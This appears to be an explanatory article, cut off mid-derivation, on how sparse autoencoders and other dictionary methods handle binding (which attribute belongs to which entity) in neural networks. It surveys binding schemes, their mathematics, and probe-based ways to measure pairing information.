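# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Binding: Finding Which Attribute Belongs to Which Entity

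## Features, sparse autoencoders and the problem of binding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each word or word fragment that the larger model processes, the SAE gives a short list of active units, each with a strength. Researchers then label the units with the concepts that set them off, such as a city, a personal name or flattery. Lists of this kind have a weakness, which two short texts are enough to show:

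> Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.
>
> Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.

Both texts mention the same two people, the same two cities and the relation of living somewhere. Their lists of concepts are therefore identical, and the list doesn't show where Alice lives. A current language model correctly answers where she lives after reading either text, so the pairing must be somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

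Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity, or which entity fills which role. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe binding in images as the ability to assign each colour, shape or other feature to the right object when a picture contains several. Similarly, a model that processes "the dog chased the cat" has to represent which animal did the chasing. Two inputs with the same entities and attributes but opposite pairings, like the texts about Alice and Bob, form a swapped pair. A "bag of features" is a description that gives the features present without their pairing. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the phrase for the simplest picture of how a network stores information.

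### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which depends only on the token, and each layer then adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its size ranges from a few hundred dimensions in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

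Most of the computation in a layer happens within one position. Attention is the exception, and it is the only route by which information about Alice can reach the position of "Paris". Each attention head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ scores how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head then adds

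$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. So queries and keys settle where information comes from, while values settle what moves.

In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The two texts in the swapped pair are identical up to and including "Alice lives in", so their activations are identical at those tokens and can differ only from the first city name onwards. The vector at that city name may hold a good deal of information besides the city. Elhage and colleagues believe that some dimensions of the residual stream are often reserved for information about tokens other than the current one.

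### Features as directions

A feature is a property that a model represents. That is a loose definition, and the literature has no agreed tighter one; Wattenberg and Viégas settle on "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". Most work assumes in addition that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that a vector carrying several features is their weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i} a_i v_i$$

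Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features most of the time. If the directions are close to perpendicular, the inner product $\langle x, v_i \rangle$ roughly recovers $a_i$. Linear probes use this fact to measure a property. Researchers collect activations for inputs with and without the property, then find its direction by training a linear classifier to separate them.

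A successful linear probe for an attribute does not prove that the network has a separate feature for it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with one unit for every combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on this network by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, although the network has no separate feature for red.

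Single neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but began to store extra ones at overlapping angles when they were rare. The overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but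 rare features are seldom active at the same time.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

To reverse superposition without labels, an SAE tries to recover a long vector of feature strengths from a short vector of activations. Many long vectors could fit the same activations, but Bricken and colleagues point out that sparsity makes the task feasible, because the long vector is almost entirely zeros and this rules out most of the candidates.

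In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries passes through an encoder, which yields a code $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. A decoder then turns the code into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

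$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values in the code, pushes most entries to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and its direction is the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. These directions together form the dictionary.

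The penalty on $z$ has a side effect, which is to shrink the latents that ought to be active along with those that ought not. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use a top-k encoder,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter fixes the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. Two later variants, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats as the state of the art, let that number vary from token to token: BatchTopK picks the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU applies a learned threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models. All of these changes are to the encoder. The decoder remains a weighted sum of dictionary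 directions, and the decoder is where the trouble with binding lies.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Information that the SAE fails to express, including which attribute belongs to which entity, may remain in the reconstruction error.

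A latent is also not the same thing as a feature of the model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the solution that SAE training reaches in an idealised case, and finds that this solution does not, in general, recover the true features. In that solution, features that overlap heavily with others come out too weak, and some vanish.

### Why a sum loses the pairing

Written out column by column, the decoder is

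$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} z_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The terms of a sum can stand in any order. What the SAE delivers is a set of active latents with a strength for each, and nothing in that set works like a bracket or an arrow to join the latent for Alice to the latent for Paris.

Coloured shapes make the loss easy to compute. Give red, blue, circle and square one dimension each, in that order. A red circle is then $(1,0,1,0)$ and a blue square is $(0,1,0,1)$, and a scene with both is $(1,1,1,1)$. A red square is $(1,0,0,1)$ and a blue circle is $(0,1,1,0)$, and these also add up to $(1,1,1,1)$. In general,

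$$(\text{red} + \text{circle}) + (\text{blue} + \text{square}) = (\text{red} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle})$$

whatever the directions are. No later processing can repair this. The two scenes have become one vector, so any function of that vector, from a linear probe to a deep network, gives the same result for both. The ambiguity also grows fast: with $n$ objects, all different in colour and shape, $n!$ scenes share a single sum, which is 2 scenes for two objects and 120 for five.

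An important qualification is that the argument concerns one vector, and an SAE normally takes as input the activation at one token position in one layer. If that position describes a single entity, the pairing is clear, since "red" and "circle" active with no other colour or shape can only mean a red circle. Pairings can become ambiguous in two situations. First, one vector may describe several entities, as the vector at the end of the text about Alice and Bob may well do. Second, an entity and its attribute may sit at different positions, so that one list of active features contains Alice and another contains Paris, and something outside both lists has to link them. An analyst who merges the lists for a whole passage creates the first situation.

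The choice of vector can matter a lot in image models. Huang and colleagues studied vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image and a summary vector for the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the information about which features went together, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *From superposition to sparse codes* that real networks combine representations approximately by addition. They added an image model's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball, and found that the sum resembled the representation of a picture containing both. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result, and ten further examples supported it against a baseline. They also report that "pink ball" minus "ball" gives roughly the direction for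 "pink", and that adding this direction to "elephant" gives roughly "pink elephant". If these equations were exact, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same representation as a pink elephant with a ball. They are only approximate, and the small difference they leave out is a natural place to look for information about which object is pink.

A pairing can therefore be lost in two ways, and only the second is a fault of the SAE. In the first, the model itself loses the pairing. Huang and colleagues report a test in which a vision-language model had to describe one block in a grid of patterns and answered "a triangle with an X inside", having merged two neighbouring blocks. In the second, the model keeps the pairing but the feature list omits it, perhaps because the two members of a swapped pair activate the same latents at slightly different strengths. Those strengths could in principle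 carry the pairing, but someone who reads only the labels of the active latents will not see it.

### Earlier forms of the problem

Neuroscientists encountered the binding problem first. Different populations of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion, so knowing which populations are active is not enough to tell which colour goes with which movement. The proposed solutions that Huang and colleagues cite include two from the early 1980s. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade argued that attention selects one location at a time and joins the features found there. Christoph von der Malsburg suggested instead that the brain binds features by timing, with neurons that respond to the same object firing in synchrony. How the brain binds features is still largely an open problem.

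The version of the binding problem closest to SAEs comes from philosophy. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is at bottom a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. One connectionist proposal was to represent a belief as a set of active features with roles built into them, so that the belief that John loves Mary becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This works for one fact, but the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally produces the same set as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary: {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The sets are identical because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

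Finer features would help, such as one for being the person who loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this would require too many features, roughly as many as there are sentences in a natural language. In the example of Alice and Bob, a thousand people and a thousand cities would need two thousand features if each person and each city had its own, but a million if each combination of person and city did. Fodor and Pylyshyn also noted that even with these finer features, the scheme cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the same sentence with cause and effect exchanged.

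Their second argument was about systematicity. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is expected if both thoughts are built from the same parts, but unexplained if "John-agent" and "John-patient" are unrelated primitives. They concluded that the mind must work with structured symbols, which a network could at most implement. This now looks like a poor forecast of what networks can do, since language models handle "the girl loves John" without difficulty. But the argument about feature sets doesn't depend on that forecast, and it applies almost word for word to a list of SAE latents.

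In 1990, Paul Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* addressed the binding problem by keeping the network and the addition but changing what the network adds. Each unit computes the product of a feature of a role and a feature of whatever fills it, and the representation is the sum of these products. Red times circle plus blue times square generally differs from red times square plus blue times circle, so the sum preserves which color belongs to which shape.

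## Ways a network can store pairings, and what a sparse dictionary makes of each

Smolensky's products are one of several ways to preserve pairings that plain addition loses. Wattenberg and Viégas survey these ways and ask what an SAE, or any other dictionary-learning method, would find in a network that used them. They expect two problems. The dictionary may contain several directions for one concept, which they call echo features. It may also miss information that the network stores and uses, which they call dark matter.

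The algebra of these schemes is exact, but most of its implications for trained networks are uncertain. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and often set in idealised conditions. They leave open whether real networks produce echo features, and call their account of how echoes affect steering speculative. Their survey omits storage by relative magnitude, a scheme that later work on small transformers has added.

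To compare the schemes, suppose a model has 10,000 features, among them "dog" and "cat", and has to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Let $x$ be the vector for the chaser and $y$ the vector for the animal it chases. If the model stores $x + y$, an SAE needs 10,000 latents to cover all the features, but the two sentences have the same vector.

### Additive matrix binding

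A cheap repair is to transform each item before adding it:

$$r = Ax + By$$

$A$ and $B$ are the same matrices for every input. $A$ may be the identity, which leaves the chaser's vector unchanged while $B$ moves the other animal's vector to a different part of the space. For example, in four dimensions, let dog be $(1,0,0,0)$ and cat $(0,1,0,0)$, and let $B$ swap the first two coordinates with the last two. This turns dog into $(0,0,1,0)$ and cat into $(0,0,0,1)$.

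| Sentence | $x + y$ | $x + By$ |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | $(1,1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0,1)$ |
| The cat chased the dog | $(1,1,0,0)$ | $(0,1,1,0)$ |

Reading the pairing back takes one inner product per question. $\langle r, A v_{\text{dog}} \rangle$ measures whether the dog is the chaser, and $\langle r, B v_{\text{dog}} \rangle$ measures whether something chased it. For the first sentence, the two inner products are 1 and 0.

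With more directions than dimensions, the readings are only approximate. If the directions are random and the space has 4,096 dimensions, each active feature typically shifts every other reading by about 1/64. Ten active features produce a total noise of about 0.05 against a signal of 1. Ten in each of $x$ and $y$ produce about 0.07, which is still harmless. A list of a hundred items with ten active features each would raise the noise to about 0.5. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore expect long lists to limit how many features a model can use with this scheme.

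Attention does something similar with the fixed matrices of its heads, so a token that has attended to $k$ others might hold

$$r = x + A_1 y_1 + \dots + A_k y_k$$

with each matrix acting as a slot for one kind of information. The match is loose. Transformers also apply nonlinear steps, the matrix of a single head has low rank and so can carry only part of the source vector, and nothing guarantees that the slots lie far apart. Still, a small transformer trained on artificial facts did learn to form an approximately additive address from an entity and a relation, as *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports.

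*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives some evidence that a real language model, GPT-2 Small, has slots too. The method rotates the activation space and splits it into perpendicular subspaces, searching for the split in which every activation has a close neighbour within each subspace. The idea is that a subspace for one variable, such as the previous token, contains only that variable's possible values, while a subspace that mixes two variables has to contain their combinations, which lie further apart. In the residual stream at layer 4, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic.

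They then patched single subspaces, replacing their contents with values from another input, in five tests based on circuits from earlier research. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means that all subspaces matter equally and values near 1 mean that a single subspace accounts for the effect. Their split averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for a random rotation. This is decent evidence for slots, but weaker evidence for matrix binding, which also requires the previous-token slot to be a linear copy of the current-token slot. The method also assumes that slots are perpendicular, but Wattenberg and Viégas warn that slots may overlap in superposition.

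It matters a lot what a slot stands for. With one slot for chasers and one for the chased, a vector that describes two chases loses the pairing again:

$$A\,\text{dog} + B\,\text{cat} + A\,\text{boy} + B\,\text{girl}$$

is the same whether the dog chased the cat and the boy chased the girl, or the dog chased the girl and the boy chased the cat. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to "John-agent" and "Mary-patient" in vector form. Slots for whole facts avoid it, since $A(\text{Alice} + \text{Paris}) + B(\text{Bob} + \text{London})$ differs from $A(\text{Alice} + \text{London}) + B(\text{Bob} + \text{Paris})$. But then the model needs another slot for every further fact.

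Now train an SAE on vectors of the form $x + By$. In the idealised case that Wattenberg and Viégas consider, each of $m$ features is present in $x$ with probability $1/m$, independently of the rest, and likewise in $y$. The result is a sparse sum of $2m$ nearly perpendicular directions,

$$\{v_1, \dots, v_m, Bv_1, \dots, Bv_m\}$$

and a capable dictionary learner will probably find them all. The 10,000 features become 20,000 latents, one for the dog as chaser and an echo of it for the dog as chased. Lists of three items would give 30,000. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a way to store trees, in which a parent is $M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$ for its two children and the rule repeats at each level. A leaf three levels down can sit in eight places, so the leaves alone would need 80,000 directions.

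The dictionary keeps the pairing in this scheme, but the pairing may still be lost in the labels. Both dog latents become active on texts about dogs, and an analyst who skims those texts could easily label both of them "dog". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that carries many latents onto their apparent duplicates. Such a map would be strong evidence for echoes and would also indicate which slot each duplicate belongs to.

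### Why the best probe may be a poor steering vector

Researchers read directions in activation space to predict what a model will do. They also add a direction to the activations, or subtract it, to change what the model does, which is called steering. The best direction for prediction is often not the best for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and use a hypothetical example about toxic text to explain how echo features could cause it.

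Imagine a layer that does nothing except add information about the previous token to each position:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If the model had a direction $v_{\text{tox}}$ for toxic content before this layer, afterwards it has $v_{\text{tox}}$ for a toxic current token and $Av_{\text{tox}}$ for a toxic previous one. A probe trained on all kinds of tokens might learn $v_{\text{tox}} + Av_{\text{tox}}$. But suppose researchers train it only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless function word such as "the". Then $v_{\text{tox}}$ is never active in the training data, and the probe learns $Av_{\text{tox}}$, which may predict very well.

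The trouble comes when someone subtracts $Av_{\text{tox}}$ to make the model less toxic, because later layers may rely mainly on $v_{\text{tox}}$. Say, purely for illustration, that the toxicity of the next word depends on

$$0.9\,\langle x, v_{\text{tox}} \rangle + 0.1\,\langle x, Av_{\text{tox}} \rangle$$

A step of length 1 against the probe direction $Av_{\text{tox}}$ lowers this score by 0.1. A step of the same length against $v_{\text{tox}} + Av_{\text{tox}}$ lowers it by 0.71, and the best step, a mixture of about nine parts $v_{\text{tox}}$ to one part $Av_{\text{tox}}$, lowers it by 0.91. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the dictionary, which only lists two toxicity latents, shows these differences, so finding the right mixture takes experiments on the model's output.

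The discrepancy itself is well documented, but echoes are not the only explanation for it, or for the best recent measurements even a likely one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

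where $\Delta\mu$ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. When $\lambda$ is large, $w_\lambda$ is just $\Delta\mu$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction tilts away from anything that varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The tilt helps a probe, which has to avoid noise. It doesn't help steering in the same way, because the aim there is to move the activation as the concept itself would move it, and that is along $\Delta\mu$.

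Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions, setting their strengths so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best probe was never the best steering direction at their main layer, and directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that they tried. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. It steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$ for sentiment, though some directions between the two did better than either.

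Echo features would not produce this result by themselves. In the toxicity example, the difference in means over the same function words also points along $Av_{\text{tox}}$, so it would steer just as badly as the probe. But echo features should make the best direction change with the kind of token the researchers train on. Testing for that change would be more informative than comparing probes with steering vectors again.

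Other results fit either account. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions given to a Llama model. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering score of only 0.156. An average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised the score from 0.132 to 0.530.

SAE latents differ in the same way. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents from two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures whether a latent responds to the words that its direction stands for. The output score measures whether boosting the latent on a neutral prompt makes the model produce those words. Few latents scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern was reversed in the last third. One early latent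 responded strongly to the word "primary", but boosting it by a large amount only made the model repeat "school". Discarding latents with low output scores raised the steering result at one layer of the larger model from 0.293 to 0.546.

So two latents with the same label can have very different effects, as Wattenberg and Viégas feared. In an appendix, they mention the simpler reason that some features describe the input and others describe the upcoming output. The split between early and late layers seems to fit this explanation better than echoes, which would put both latents in the same layer, related by a fixed matrix.

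### Outer-product binding

Additive matrix binding fails on two simultaneous chases because its slots are fixed in advance. Outer-product binding lets each item serve as the label for the other:

$$r = x y^\top$$

This is a square table of numbers, with $x_i y_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Exchanging the animals gives $yx^\top$, which is generally a different table. Multiplying by one member of the pair returns the other, up to scale, since $r y = x\,(y^\top y) = \lVert y \rVert^2 x$. For two chases, with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other,

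$$(\text{dog}\;\text{cat}^\top + \text{boy}\;\text{girl}^\top)\,\text{cat} = \text{dog}$$

The boy drops out because the vectors for "girl" and "cat" are perpendicular. A model that stored this table could answer who chased the cat, no matter how many other chases it had added to the table.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the table has nearly 17 million entries, but a residual stream of that width has room for only 4,096. A network would have to use some linear map $\pi$ to compress the table into a vector of ordinary size. Proposed maps include the elementwise product, which keeps only the table's main diagonal, and circular convolution, which adds up the entries along each diagonal.

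If $x$ is a sparse sum of features with strengths $a_i$, and $y$ one with strengths $b_j$, then

$$r = \pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

Every ordered pair of features now has its own direction, so the 10,000 features give 10,000², or 100 million, pair directions. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) derives this explicitly for the case where a pair's direction is the elementwise product of the two original directions.

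Frady and colleagues also cite a standard result that recovering a sparse code with $K$ active entries out of $M$ takes at least $C K \log(M/K)$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. If each item has 10 active features out of 10,000, one item needs about $69C$ dimensions. Additive matrix binding has 20 active entries out of 20,000 and needs about $138C$. The outer product has 100 active entries out of 100 million and needs about $1{,}382C$, assuming that its directions behave like random ones. This is twenty times as many dimensions as one item needs, which is a large but not unreasonable increase.

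Learning the directions is the harder part. If each feature is present once in 10,000 vectors, a given ordered pair occurs once in 100 million. Ten billion training tokens would then contain each feature about a million times and each pair about a hundred times. Even the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 would have room for less than a sixth of the pairs. Real frequencies are very uneven, so the dictionary would probably have latents for the common conjunctions and none for the others. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to get a latent, but "inspiring architecture" is too rare. The model would represent this combination without a matching entry in the dictionary, which is what they mean by dark matter.

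The figure of 100 million assumes that both items range over all 10,000 features. If $y$ can only be one of two role vectors, one for "chaser" and one for "chased", then $\pi(xy^\top)$ is one of two fixed linear maps applied to $x$. This is additive matrix binding again, with 20,000 directions. Smolensky's products of roles and fillers therefore need not produce a huge number of directions if there are few roles.

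Some SAE catalogues look combinatorial. Wattenberg and Viégas note that Bricken and colleagues found one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. If such latents are products of simpler features, a method that factored them would make the catalogue much shorter. These latents may instead be an artefact of training. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a forum post, discusses the concern that the sparsity penalty favours a single latent for two features that often occur together, even when the model stores them separately. A conjunction latent is therefore weak evidence that the model multiplies simpler features together. The direct evidence is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text,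 and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

### Shared identifiers and pointers

A transformer can keep the two members of a pair in separate vectors, with Alice at one position and Paris at another, and store only the link between them.

One kind of link is a pointer, which adds the location of the partner:

$$r = t_i + A_r\,p_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector of the current token, $p_j$ encodes position $j$, and $A_r$ is a matrix for relation $r$. To find where Alice lives, the model would read $j$ from her vector and fetch whatever is at position $j$.

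The other kind is a shared identifier, which works like a customer number that appears in two tables of a database. Both tokens carry the same marker in a small subspace, and a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts it. Tokens $i$ and $j$ belong together when

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_j$$

Suppose the markers have two dimensions. Alice has $(0.9, 0.1)$ and Paris $(0.8, 0.2)$, while Bob has $(-0.3, 0.9)$ and London $(-0.2, 1.0)$. The distance from Alice to Paris is 0.14 and from Alice to London 1.42, which indicates that Alice lives in Paris. If the text swapped the cities, Paris would have a marker close to Bob's. The particular values don't matter, so Alice could have $(-0.5, -0.6)$ in another text and the model would work just as well, as long as her city had nearly the same marker.

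This is a problem for dictionary learning, which depends on directions that recur. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the markers within a text only have to lie far enough apart, so across texts they could be effectively random and form no clusters. An SAE would then learn no latents for them. Its 10,000 latents would still represent people, cities and so on, and the markers would end up in the reconstruction error. Paris would activate the same latents whether Alice or Bob lived there. Even if a latent picked up part of a marker, it would respond to Alice, Paris and thousands of unrelated words, and nobody could give it a sensible label.

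The problem would be less severe in a model that gave the same marker to the first person in every text, because an SAE would then have a regular direction to learn, which an analyst could label "first person mentioned". Pointers should also be easier for an SAE to capture, because positions recur from text to text. Identifiers are less hypothetical than outer products, since Wattenberg and Viégas take the idea from Feng and Steinhardt, who found evidence for it in language models.

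Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors instead of the vectors themselves. They have some reason to expect these differences to encode relations. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the squared distance between two token vectors, after a fixed linear map, roughly equals the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. The approach suits identifiers less well. Two tokens with the same marker differ by about zero in the marker subspace, so the binding would show up only as latents that stay inactive.

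### Relative magnitude

The last scheme adds no directions at all. It stores order in how strongly each item is present:

$$r = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

With dog as $(1,0)$, cat as $(0,1)$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, "the dog chased the cat" becomes $(2,1)$ and "the cat chased the dog" becomes $(1,2)$. The pairing can be read back by comparing the resulting vector's inner products with the dog and cat vectors, since the chaser's is larger. *Order by Scale* reports a mechanism of this type in a small attention-only transformer.

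The SAE still represents the 10,000 features with 10,000 latents. Both sentences activate the latents for dog and cat, and only the strengths differ. Those strengths encode the pairing, so an analyst who records each latent only as on or off loses it. An SAE may also devote a latent to comparing the strengths, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found in a toy model.

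A model that uses strength to encode order can't freely use it for anything else, such as its confidence that the animal is a dog. The scheme also fails when one vector holds two chases, because the sum $2\,\text{dog} + \text{cat} + 2\,\text{boy} + \text{girl}$ doesn't specify whether the dog chased the cat or the girl. Fixed slots for chaser and chased have the same problem.

Longer sequences are possible if each item has its own scale, which is what Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found in small recurrent networks. These networks read a text one token at a time and keep a single running vector. Csordás and colleagues trained them to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored every token in the same direction wherever it occurred, and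 marked position $j$ by a scale of roughly

$$s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

in which the exponential term does most of the work. The researchers call these onion representations, because a network reads them by peeling. The token with the largest scale dominates the vector, so the network outputs it, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which exposes the next one. Ordinary linear probes could not recover the sequence.

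To check this, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one stored token with another by adding the scaled difference between them. In networks with 64 units, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. An intervention that assumed a separate subspace for each position never worked in those networks, but it worked 91% of the time with 512 units and always with 1,024. So networks trained on the same task used magnitudes when they were small and separate subspaces when they were large. Giving each symbol its own direction in each position would require nearly 300 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion needs only 30.

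Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models could be under similar pressure, since they fit a huge number of features into a fairly small residual stream. However, an onion has to be read in order, and a model that must answer "Where does Bob live?" needs direct access to one fact among several. Comparing the strengths of two items avoids the peeling, but works only for very short lists.

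### What to look for in a dictionary

In the model with 10,000 features, we would expect the following under each scheme. These symptoms can suggest which scheme a network uses but can't prove it, because a network may mix schemes and an SAE may introduce patterns of its own.

| Scheme | What the dictionary shows | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, $x + y$ | 10,000 latents and no pairing | Both members of a swapped pair have the same activation, so the model itself has lost the pairing |
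| Additive matrix binding, $Ax + By$ | About 20,000 latents, with an echo for each concept | Latents with the same label but different roles, and one linear map that carries many of them onto their duplicates |
| Outer-product binding, $\pi(xy^\top)$ | The commonest of up to 100 million conjunctions | Very narrow latents for frequent combinations, and larger reconstruction errors on rare ones |
| Shared identifiers, $A_{\text{id}}t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}t_j$ | About 10,000 latents, with few or none for the markers | The same latents for both members of a swapped pair, and wrong pairings in the model's answers when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations |
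| Relative magnitude, $\alpha x + \beta y$ | About 10,000 latents, the same ones active for either order | Strengths that trade places when the order does, and outputs that change order when someone rescales a latent |

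## Measuring how much pairing information an activation holds

An SAE can lose a pairing only if the activation contained it, so the first step is to measure how much pairing information the activation holds. Huang and colleagues measure this in bits, using linear probes and some nonlinear variants. Their experiments use images, where every possible object is easy to list, but the definitions apply equally well to people and cities.

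### Pairings in bits

The method starts from a list of features and a list of possible objects, each of which is a combination of features. The feature code $F$ of a scene has a 1 for every feature that is present somewhere in the scene and a 0 for every feature that is absent. The object code $O$ does the same for whole objects. With the features in the order red, blue, circle, square, and the objects in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square, a swapped pair has these codes:

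| Scene | $F$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0,1)$ |
| Red square and blue circle | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $(0,1,1,0)$ |

$F$ is the bag of features. Anyone who knows $O$ can work out $F$, but not the other way round.

The entropy $H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$ measures how uncertain the object code is before anyone looks at the activation $Z$. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(O \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of $Z$. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the difference:

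$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

For the two scenes, an activation holds 0 bits of pairing information if the model stores the plain sum of the features, and 1 bit if the two activations differ at all.

The trouble with $I(O;Z)$ is that it also counts knowledge of the features. Suppose each picture contains just one of the four objects, all equally likely. Then $H(O)$ is 2 bits, and a plain sum of colour and shape captures both of them, although a picture with one object has no pairing to get wrong. The conditional form corrects for this. Since $O$ determines $F$, the information about $O$ splits into information about $F$ and whatever $Z$ adds once $F$ is known, so

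$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

This gives $2 - 2 = 0$ bits for the pictures with one object, and $1 - 0 = 1$ bit for a model that distinguishes the swapped pair. The maximum is $H(O) - H(F)$. For a text where five known people live in five known cities, one per city, the maximum is $\log_2 120$, or 6.9 bits.

### From a probe's loss to a bound

Nobody can compute $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a vector with hundreds of dimensions. Instead, researchers train a probe that takes $z$ and assigns a probability $q(o \mid z)$ to each object code. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(o \mid z)$ for the correct code. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit and 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. If $p(o \mid z)$ is the true probability, the loss splits into two terms:

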